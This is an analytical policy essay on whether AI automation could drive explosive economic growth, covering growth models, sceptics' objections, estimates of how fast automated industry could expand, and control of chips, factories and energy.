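# Policy issues in a period of explosive technological growth: property, security, distribution and governance

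## What explosive growth would be, and how likely it is

Explosive growth means growth of world output above 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in a little over two and a half years; at its recent rate of about 3%, it doubles roughly every 23 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), uses the 30% threshold. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also requires output to be 30% above its previous peak, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

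People who take explosive growth seriously expect it to come from machines that replace workers rather than assist them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Under full automation, machines can do virtually all economically valuable work, physical as well as cognitive. In a technology explosion, automated research compresses many decades of technological progress into a few years. An industrial explosion is rapid, self-sustaining growth in physical production that starts once machines build the machines that replace workers. The labour share is the fraction of national income that pays for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets.

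These conditions can arrive separately. AGI without capable robots, for example, might transform research while factories kept growing at an ordinary speed.

### Why growth might accelerate

Growth has accelerated before. On the estimates Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The ancient figures are very uncertain, and many economists think growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, rather than accelerating gradually over a long period, as Davidson thinks.

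His explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, but not the same machine or worker, so an economy that doubles its workers, machines and stock of ideas more than doubles its output. Around 1880 the loop broke in the richest countries, because families there began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Income per head in the leading economies has since grown at a steady 2% or so a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because output can buy more computers even where it no longer leads to more people.

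Erdil and Besiroglu express the condition in a small model. Output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^β, where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the stock of machines (including computers) and β measures how strongly output responds to more machines. Technology improves with research, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth speeds up continually if β + *r* is greater than 1. In a widely used estimate for the United States, *r* is about 0.32, so β only needs to exceed 0.68. If doubling the machines doubles output, β is 1 and the condition holds easily.

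They also find that explosive growth needs no technological progress if digital workers are cheap enough. They assume that a computer able to match a human worker costs about $15,000, a figure they derive from a rough estimate of how much computation a brain performs. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that machines can do all of a worker's job. Most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

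### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) focuses more on technology than on output. It claims that automated research would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

Human research effort, meaning the amount of thinking that goes into research, grows by less than 5% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution, and estimate its growth from two trends. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends allow AI research effort to grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while the AI contribution is small. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, which they expect within two decades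 and perhaps within one, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

More thinking does not bring proportionally more progress. Easy discoveries run out, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another. After an allowance for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade, close to a doubling every year, to deliver a century of progress. In their conservative scenario AI reaches the human level just when training runs can grow no larger, and efficiency gains slow down as well. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold in a decade, which they translate into more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace. (Their text elsewhere gives ten billion-fold for this scenario, but fivefold growth compounds to the smaller number, which is also the one in their table.)

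The conservative scenario does not assume that AI improves its own software, with each improvement making the next one easier. They put the odds of such a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

Research also takes more than thinking. Drug trials take years, building particle accelerators takes longer, and laboratories have to be built too. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in research effort about tenfold, to 10,000-fold. They also argue that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if high-energy physics did not advance at all. Researchers with almost unlimited time to think could also design better experiments, learn more from old data and replace some trials with simulations.

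However, the tenfold allowance is a judgement that no measurement supports. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, each additional unit of thinking adds less while the number of laboratories stays fixed, so even a thousand times more thinking may add little. Whether a century of progress could happen in a decade therefore depends less on the 25-fold figure, which could be far too high without weakening the argument, than on how well thinking can replace physical experiments.

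### Why the acceleration would be uneven

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology would speed up while much else would not. People would still read, argue, sleep and learn at the same speed as now, and many political institutions keep rigid schedules. By contrast, if every process in society ran ten times faster, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time.

They illustrate the problem by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed launching a nuclear torpedo from his submarine, would have less than an hour to persuade his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in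 the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

For people living through it, a tenfold speed-up in technology would be like having technology develop at its historical pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have nine tenths less time to understand the same events. AI advisers could make up for some of the lost time, since they would also summarise and analyse faster, but a person or assembly with the authority to decide would still have to take in the advice.

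### The case against

Sceptics disagree with different steps of the argument. The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) put the gain from AI at about 1% of GDP over a decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the average cost saving per task, and both numbers were small. He denies that AI will do enough of the economy's work within ten years to matter much. His estimate depends heavily on his initial list of tasks, and it does not address an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

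Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that rapid gains in AI's abilities lead to rapid change in society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Firms had to reorganise their work before they could benefit from those inventions, and regulators and customers adapted slowly, so the effects took decades to spread. On this view, hospitals may take years to start using a model that passes every test.

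The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's study and called 30% growth very unlikely. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* he first objects that the past tenfold rise in growth, from 0.3% to 3%, is a poor precedent for a rise from 3% to 30%, because the ratio depends on the ancient figure, which nobody knows well. He argues that we can be confident from history only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded part of this but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds.

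Jones's main objection is that bottlenecks could hold back growth. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and spending shifts towards whatever remains slow and expensive, so the industry's share of the economy shrinks. In 2018 one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine, but agriculture now makes up only a couple of percent of American GDP, down from about half. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, but overall economic growth has not accelerated. Jones adds that even full automation might not remove the bottlenecks, because some services do not improve with more machines. For example, doubling the number of self-driving cars in a city would not halve the time people take to get to work.

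How much bottlenecks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the product of one task replaces that of another. If AI makes some tasks infinitely productive while the output of the others stays the same, the usual formula implies that total output rises by the factor (1/*h*)^(σ/(1−σ)), where *h* is the share of tasks not automated. Davidson, in his reply to Jones, takes σ to be two thirds. Automating half of all tasks then raises output fourfold, equivalent to about five years of growth at 30%. Jones had calculated a rise of only 50%, or about a year and a half of such growth, which implies a σ of a little under 0.4 in the same formula. With nine tenths of tasks automated, output would rise a hundredfold on Davidson's value and about fourfold on Jones's. Explosive growth could thus begin under partial automation, but on either value it would stop unless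 AI kept automating new tasks.

Jones also raises political obstacles. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would make airports, aircraft and pilots' skills worthless almost as soon as they had paid for themselves, and the people who own them would try to prevent it. Davidson accepts that resistance could cause long delays but doubts that it could succeed everywhere. By the end of the exchange, their views were closer. Jones found a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that such growth is less likely the longer it has to last.

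### Where matters stood at the end of 2026

AI has improved faster than many sceptics expected. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates were closer to four months. METR has since warned that its tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably.

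More importantly, AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the chips and data centres that train a model) had not caused it. Human researchers remained in charge and used the models mainly as assistants, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports.

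This is the best outside evidence so far, but it is weaker than the headline suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions that other critics, including researchers at rival companies, doubt the study's rigour or point to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on compute.

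Informal polls of Anthropic employees bear on the argument about bottlenecks. Respondents reported that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while the company as a whole advanced about twice as fast. METR gave the polls very little weight, but if they are even roughly right, most of the individual gain is lost before it speeds up the company's overall progress. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that finding.

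Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November it told investors that it had met this threshold. It based that decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress and, as Zinner (2026) stresses in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, not on what current models had shown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's July models were already past the threshold.

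AI progress can double in speed without accelerating further. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models AI progress as a set of feedback loops and multiplies together the strengths of the links in each loop. Her rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be growing stronger. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successors without human help but might be able to in the near future.

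All of this concerns AI research, and none of it measures economic output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion of capabilities is already under way but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable expectation for advanced economies, and that this would itself be a very large change. They contrast this with forecasts from the AI industry and people close to it: Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of economic doublings in the 2030s. Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

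Forecasts for the whole century differ just as widely. In a survey that Davidson cites, experts expected income per head to grow by an average of 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all were at least 90% sure that it would stay below 5%. The survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even, but warn against confidence in that number. The economists' case against explosive growth is strong for the next decade or so, when people will still do many important tasks. It is weaker over longer periods because it assumes that machines will remain unable to do some work, and nobody has shown which work that would be.

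### From production to decisions

Governments could face most of the resulting problems well before growth reaches 30%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to cause most of them even without an industrial explosion.

The policy problems of explosive growth are linked. The faster machines can make more machines, the more is at stake in who owns chips, factories and energy, and in who can claim resources that nobody owns yet. As wages make up less of total income, ownership increasingly determines who receives it. States that now rely largely on taxes from work and consumption would have to tax whoever receives that income. Industrial capacity and revenue also support a government's power over other countries and its own citizens. Parliaments, courts and treaty conferences would have to make decisions on all these issues on schedules designed for an economy growing at 3% a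 year.

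## How automated production could expand itself

A factory owner who buys more machines today also has to find people to run them. Hiring workers away from another firm does not enlarge the country's workforce, and a new generation takes about two decades to grow up. When the number of machines rises but the workforce barely grows, each new machine adds less output than the one before. The United States therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of what it reinvests only replaces worn-out equipment.

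If factories could make workers as well as machines, this limit would disappear. Robots from one factory could staff the next, along with the mines and power stations that serve it. Growth would then depend on how quickly this whole set of industries could build a copy of itself. Unlike Davidson's feedback loop, this one would work without new ideas.

The most detailed estimate of how fast automated production could expand itself comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), sets out the calculations.

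### What a robot worker would cost

Binder argues that AGI would soon lead to capable robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and remote-controlled manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, but these machines lacked a cheap operator. Hands matter less than one might expect, since amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook. An AI that could do every remote job would already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it could operate such machines too.

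This is plausible, but it leaves open how long the step would take. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, predicts that the automation of physical work will lag behind that of cognitive work, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect.

Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour. If it worked every hour of the year, it would do about $263,000 worth of work and earn back its price in six weeks. The $30,000 is a guess at what a mass-produced robot would cost. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one, while *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $100,000 the payback time would be 20 weeks, and at $300,000 almost 14 months.

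The example also leaves out repairs and the computers that control the robot. Binder estimates that one AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could replace more than a hundred workers. The worker figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

More importantly, $30 an hour is the price of labour while workers are scarce. Millions of robots would push that price down, and each would need tools, materials and a building to work in. A six-week payback time would give investors a reason to rush to build the first robots, but it does not mean the economy could double in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation and get a payback time of five months. They raise their estimate to between one and two years once they count the cost of building new factories quickly, then lower it to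 about a year because AI would also make robots cheaper to build.

### The fastest possible growth

To find out how quickly the whole economy could copy itself, Binder uses input-output tables. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The latest detailed American set covers 402 industries in 2017. (The technical calculation uses the 398 for which the products and the industries match.)

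The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Suppose, for example, that an economy has 100 machines, some in a steelworks and the rest in a workshop. Each steelworks machine makes ten tonnes of steel a year. Each workshop machine can build three new machines a year, using ten tonnes of steel for each.

The best arrangement puts 75 machines in the steelworks and 25 in the workshop. The steelworks then makes 750 tonnes, exactly enough for the 75 machines that the workshop can build. If five old machines wear out, the economy ends the year with 170 machines, which is growth of 70%. It can grow at the same rate next year if it divides its machines in the same proportions. Any other arrangement is slower. With 50 machines in each place, the steel runs out after 50 new machines, and the economy grows by only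 45%.

If every machine needs an operator and there are only 100 people, the additional machines stand idle. If robots can operate the machines instead, and each robot takes a tenth as much steel and workshop time as a machine, the economy can build about 68 machines with their robots, and growth falls only from 70% to about 63%. If each robot takes as much steel and workshop time as a machine, growth falls to about 33%.

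Binder solves the same problem for hundreds of industries at once. Let *x* be a list of what each industry produces in a year. The condition is

*x* = *Mx* + *Wx* + *gCx*

where *M* records the materials and services that production uses up, *W* the replacement of worn-out equipment and *C* the equipment and buildings that each industry must own. The maximum growth rate is the value of *g* at which some mix of industries satisfies this equation, with nothing left over for consumers.

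In the resulting economy, construction rises from 5% of output today to 20% and machinery from 1% to 17%, while robots and data centres together make up only 2%. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters hardly affect the calculation, because factories do not need them to build more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds similar rates in less detailed data for other rich countries, so the result does not seem to be peculiar to the United States.

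### What changes the result

The table gives the doubling time in years, calculated from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at the expected cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
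| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume as much as a standard savings model predicts | 3.0 | 2.2 |

In Binder's technical results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, with plants running as they do now. This cuts the growth rate by about 40%, which contradicts his essay's claim that the increase would not slow growth significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

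Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory could have been growing elsewhere. If capital would grow at rate *a* without delays, and each investment takes *L* years to come into use, growth settles at the rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*). For an economy that would otherwise double in ten months, a six-month delay raises the doubling time to 14 months and a two-year delay raises it to 22. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

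Saving has a larger effect than any of the physical costs in the table. According to Binder, an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. With plants running as they do now, the savings model in the last row implies growth of about 26% a year, just below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest more than this because those that do not will fall behind. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that production ultimately serves people, who can only want so many cars. Output could double several times before that matters, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, continued growth would depend on new wants or on rivalry between the machines' owners.

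Firms could also speed growth up by redesigning production for cheap robot labour, still without inventing anything, and the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect. They could do without offices and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could even return to older methods that use more labour but less machinery, as a 1947 steel mill did for each tonne of steel. Binder's central estimate for all these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the original result, since several of the adjustments extrapolate far beyond the data.

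### The assumption that carries the result

How fast automated production could expand depends almost entirely on whether the industries that make capital goods are fully automated. If machines can do all the work in mines, steelworks, power stations and building sites, none of the costs that Binder considers brings growth back to anything near 3% a year. He concludes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. This is largely correct for physical output, but not necessarily for GDP. The economist Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP is "not a quantity". Steel and electricity output could double every year while the shift in spending that Jones describes kept measured GDP growing much more slowly, so Jones's objection and Binder's calculation can both be right.

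Binder also assumes that the proportions in the tables would stay the same even if the economy changed enormously. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy he was projecting was similar to the one he had measured, whereas Binder raises machinery's share of output sixteenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this kind of extrapolation as a reason not to be confident in explosive growth. The sceptic in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the subject in Asterisk, adds that a simplification that is harmless in the setting a model was built for can determine the model's results when economists apply it elsewhere.

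A few tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This is more optimistic than the formula for bottlenecks in the previous section, which holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Binder's argument only works if the freed workers can do the remaining task. They could easily learn to carry boxes, but learning to adjust the machines that make advanced chips would be slow.

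Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that chips would be the bottleneck. Binder answered that chip-making needs only a small share of total capital, so more spending could make up for long delivery times. He conceded that he had not investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry in his data. An industry average would not show, for example, that one indispensable machine takes years to build.

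Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, because Binder's figures depend on a technology that does not yet exist.

### The first few years

Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, output would not double within a year. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few robots and few of the machine tools that robot factories would need. Investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories.

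The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this period with 71 broad industries. It uses electricity and other utilities as a measure of overall size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. Machinery and metals double within months, but utilities take four to five years under the assumptions Binder considers most plausible. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, utilities first double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. With plants running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

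Saving more would not shorten this period much, because above a savings rate of about 70% the economy is already expanding its machine-making industries as fast as it can. Tearing down houses and shops for parts would shorten it by a few months at most.

These timings assume a planner who knows which industries to expand and directs investment to them from the first day. Real investors would be slower because they would make mistakes and wait for one another. But firms would probably have built many robots and data centres before full automation, which would shorten the start-up period. Binder mentions both effects but does not estimate them.

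Many firms might also be slow to adopt the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Binder replies that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that AI workers would fit into existing jobs more easily than earlier inventions did. People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. But downloading a program is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so this precedent is more relevant to office work than to industry.

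### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar describe a longer path with three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones while it advises them and coordinates whole factories. Better individual work would double output, better management would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together these would raise output twelvefold, which they round to about ten.

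This stage needs the least new technology, but the tenfold figure is weak. It depends on average firms being able to match the best ones, which are about three times as productive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the gap much lower, with plants at the 90th percentile producing about 50% more than average from the same inputs. It treats only a third of the spread between plants as removable through better management and similar improvements. The tenfold figure also largely ignores the extra machines and materials that faster workers would use.

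In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories become fully autonomous. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, although elsewhere in the note it gives "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Robots would become cheaper as firms gained experience, and Forethought expects between one and five doublings before the growth rate doubles. This stage is speculative because nobody has built a self-sufficient set of robot factories, but Binder's calculation supports the rough speed.

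The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble objects from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar infer how quickly this kind of production could double from how quickly animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but animals don't have to make steel or computer chips to do so. No existing technology supports the estimate, so a government has little reason to plan around a specific number of days or weeks.

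### Minerals, energy and heat

Minerals are unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would have little effect on the total. Copper is one of the harder cases. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the copper content of average ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times larger, miners would be working ore containing about 0.15% copper. That is close to the point at which copper no longer forms separate grains and extraction could take a hundred to a thousand times more energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant, but motors and transformers would be larger and heavier.

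The economy would use up most oil reserves by the time it had grown fourfold. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, Binder expects it to double in closer to two years than one at today's costs, and in about a year and a half at the costs projected for 2030. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was too little when a reader questioned it.

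Heat sets a firmer limit, because almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If nuclear or fossil energy use grew a hundredfold, it would add about four watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the economy and its energy use both doubled every year, energy use would reach this level in less than seven years.

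Solar power would add less heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but it needs a lot of land. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots that each use as much power as a human body. Physical limits leave room for enormous expansion, but yearly doubling on Earth could hardly last more than a decade or two.

### Whether competition would defeat restraint

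Governments could still slow the expansion. They control permits for mines, factories and power lines, but the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AGI removes regulatory delays entirely. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop growth altogether. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring one. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, which could also produce weapons. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the technology.

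The risk of falling behind is a strong argument against a country limiting its growth alone. Suppose two equal economies could each double in ten months by reinvesting all their output, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the one that reinvests everything would produce about twice as much as the other. A government that expected this would find it hard to keep strict limits while a rival of similar size had none.

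Restraint would not necessarily fail everywhere, however. A small country that ignored an agreement would start far behind. If its industry were a thousandth the size of the restrained countries' industry, it would need ten doublings to catch up. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, that would take at least ten years, plus the slow start-up period. The other countries would have time to notice and could respond by changing their own policy or refusing to sell the country chips and machine tools. In Binder's own model, the necessary machinery would be scarce in the early years, even though he argues that an automated economy could arise almost anywhere.

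Governments also have options between a ban and no rules. A safety rule that delays each factory by a month slows growth far less than a ban would, so a country has less to gain by refusing to adopt it. Large factories and power stations are also hard to hide, which would help governments check that others were keeping an agreement.

Competition thus puts a major power at a disadvantage if it holds back alone, and the disadvantage grows the longer it does so. An agreement to hold back could still work if it included the largest economies and the main suppliers of chips and machine tools, and if they acted before other countries had built their own supply.

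## Who would control chips, factories and energy

An agreement to hold back would depend on the suppliers of chips and machine tools because there are so few of them. They would have similar power inside a single country. When machines build machines, a company or government that can withhold a necessary input can decide how fast everyone else grows. This power depends more on how many suppliers there are, and how long a customer would need to replace them, than on the input's share of output. Robots and data centres together make up only 2% of output in Binder's fully automated economy, but nothing else could expand without them.

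### The assets that matter most

Chip-making equipment has the fewest suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it spent more than two decades developing them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make the large majority of the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, although Google and Amazon design their own. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips use.

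Even an experienced company takes years to build a new chip factory. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. A country that also had to develop the manufacturing equipment would need far longer, unless automated research shortened the work.

A handful of American and Chinese companies train frontier models, the most capable at any given time, but competitors can often catch up within months. Robots would also be hard to monopolise. Humanoid robots contain much the same kinds of parts as cars, as Binder points out, so large carmakers could start building them. China has an early advantage, since it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and makes most of the rare-earth magnets that robot motors need.

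Thousands of companies generate electricity, and China produces about a third of the world's supply, more than twice as much as the United States. But a data centre needs a lot of power in one place, where a single company usually owns the grid. In Binder's model, electricity supply takes about four years to double, so competitors would not be able to reproduce a large grid connection quickly. Little land has power, water and a building permit, and governments control the permits within their territory.

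In a technology explosion, know-how would become a weaker source of control, because AI might rediscover trade secrets or design better chips. AI could not issue itself permits, however, so existing factories, grid connections and permits would become more valuable.

### How a lead could become permanent

If two companies double their output every year and one started two years before the other, the earlier one will stay four times as large. To increase that ratio, it has to reinvest a larger share of its output than its rival does or hold its rival back.

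A company would rarely gain control just by reinvesting more than its rivals, because outside investors would normally lend to a slower-growing rival whose factories were just as profitable. But those loans would be of little use if the leader had already bought the inputs the rival needed.

Exclusive supply contracts are one way for a company to gain control of chips and machinery. Long contracts often have a legitimate purpose, because a chipmaker may not risk building a factory without guaranteed buyers. But a company that reserves most of the world's advanced chips for three years also keeps them from its competitors. Such contracts would be most valuable in the first years of an industrial explosion, when machinery would be scarce.

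Companies can also buy up sites with access to power, and competition for these can be fierce. In August 2026 Texas's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its record peak demand. About 90% came from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

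Many of these projects may never be built. The state's chief utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT conditionally placed projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and another 128 gigawatts in a second tier, and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study. Most projects had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt to enter the study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt data centre, that is $50 million, a small fraction of the tens of billions it would cost to build.

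A proposed standard contract would let ERCOT reallocate a customer's capacity in some circumstances. The regulator's staff have also asked whether to stop customers from transferring their contracts. Both measures would make it harder to profit from reserving power without using it.

Patents could block competitors in a similar way. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. If a century of progress took a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a patent would last through two centuries of progress at today's pace. A company with millions of automated researchers could patent both what it planned to use and the alternatives its competitors would need.

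Under rapid change, secrecy and control over physical inputs would probably protect a technological leader better than patents, unless governments made patents much faster to obtain and enforce. American and British courts have ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor, so a company would need people who had contributed enough to each invention to qualify as its inventors. Patenting an invention also makes it public, and patents apply only in the countries that grant them and take years to enforce. The US government can use a patented invention without permission if it pays compensation.

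Leading companies can also influence regulation. Regulators often need these companies' engineers to help write rules such as testing requirements. A rule that requires months of testing costs a large company little relative to its revenue but may keep a small one out of the market.

### What a government could do

| Form of control | Who decides | Who profits | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
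| Private ownership under competition law | Company boards, with courts stepping in later | Shareholders | Courts act after the lead has become permanent |
| Utility-style regulation | A regulator sets prices and terms of access | Shareholders up to a limit, and customers | The regulator sets the limit too high or too low |
| Public equity stake | Managers, with the state as a shareholder | Shareholders and the treasury | The state profits from a monopoly it should restrain |
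| Licensing and export control | Officials | Companies that get licences | Officials choose arbitrarily, or buyers find substitutes |
| Emergency requisition | The head of government | The state, after compensating owners | Emergency powers outlast the emergency |
| Nationalisation | One government | The treasury | No independent owner can refuse an abuse |
| Joint state project | Several governments | Its members | Members cannot agree quickly enough |
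| Open global investment | Companies and their host government | Shareholders worldwide | The host government overrides foreign owners |

Competition law is the least intrusive option but also the slowest. American law allows a company to be large but forbids it to gain or keep a monopoly by excluding rivals. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. An economy that doubled every year would have grown about thirtyfold in that time. To be useful, competition authorities would have to block exclusive contracts and takeovers before they took effect.

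A utility regulator could require the owner of a data centre or chip factory to serve all customers on the same terms. It would normally also cap prices at a level that gives the owner just enough return to make the investment worthwhile. If capital elsewhere could double in a year during an industrial explosion, that return would be nearly 100%, and investors would not build anything under the regulator's control if their returns were limited to 10%. An equal-access rule would work better than a price cap during explosive growth.

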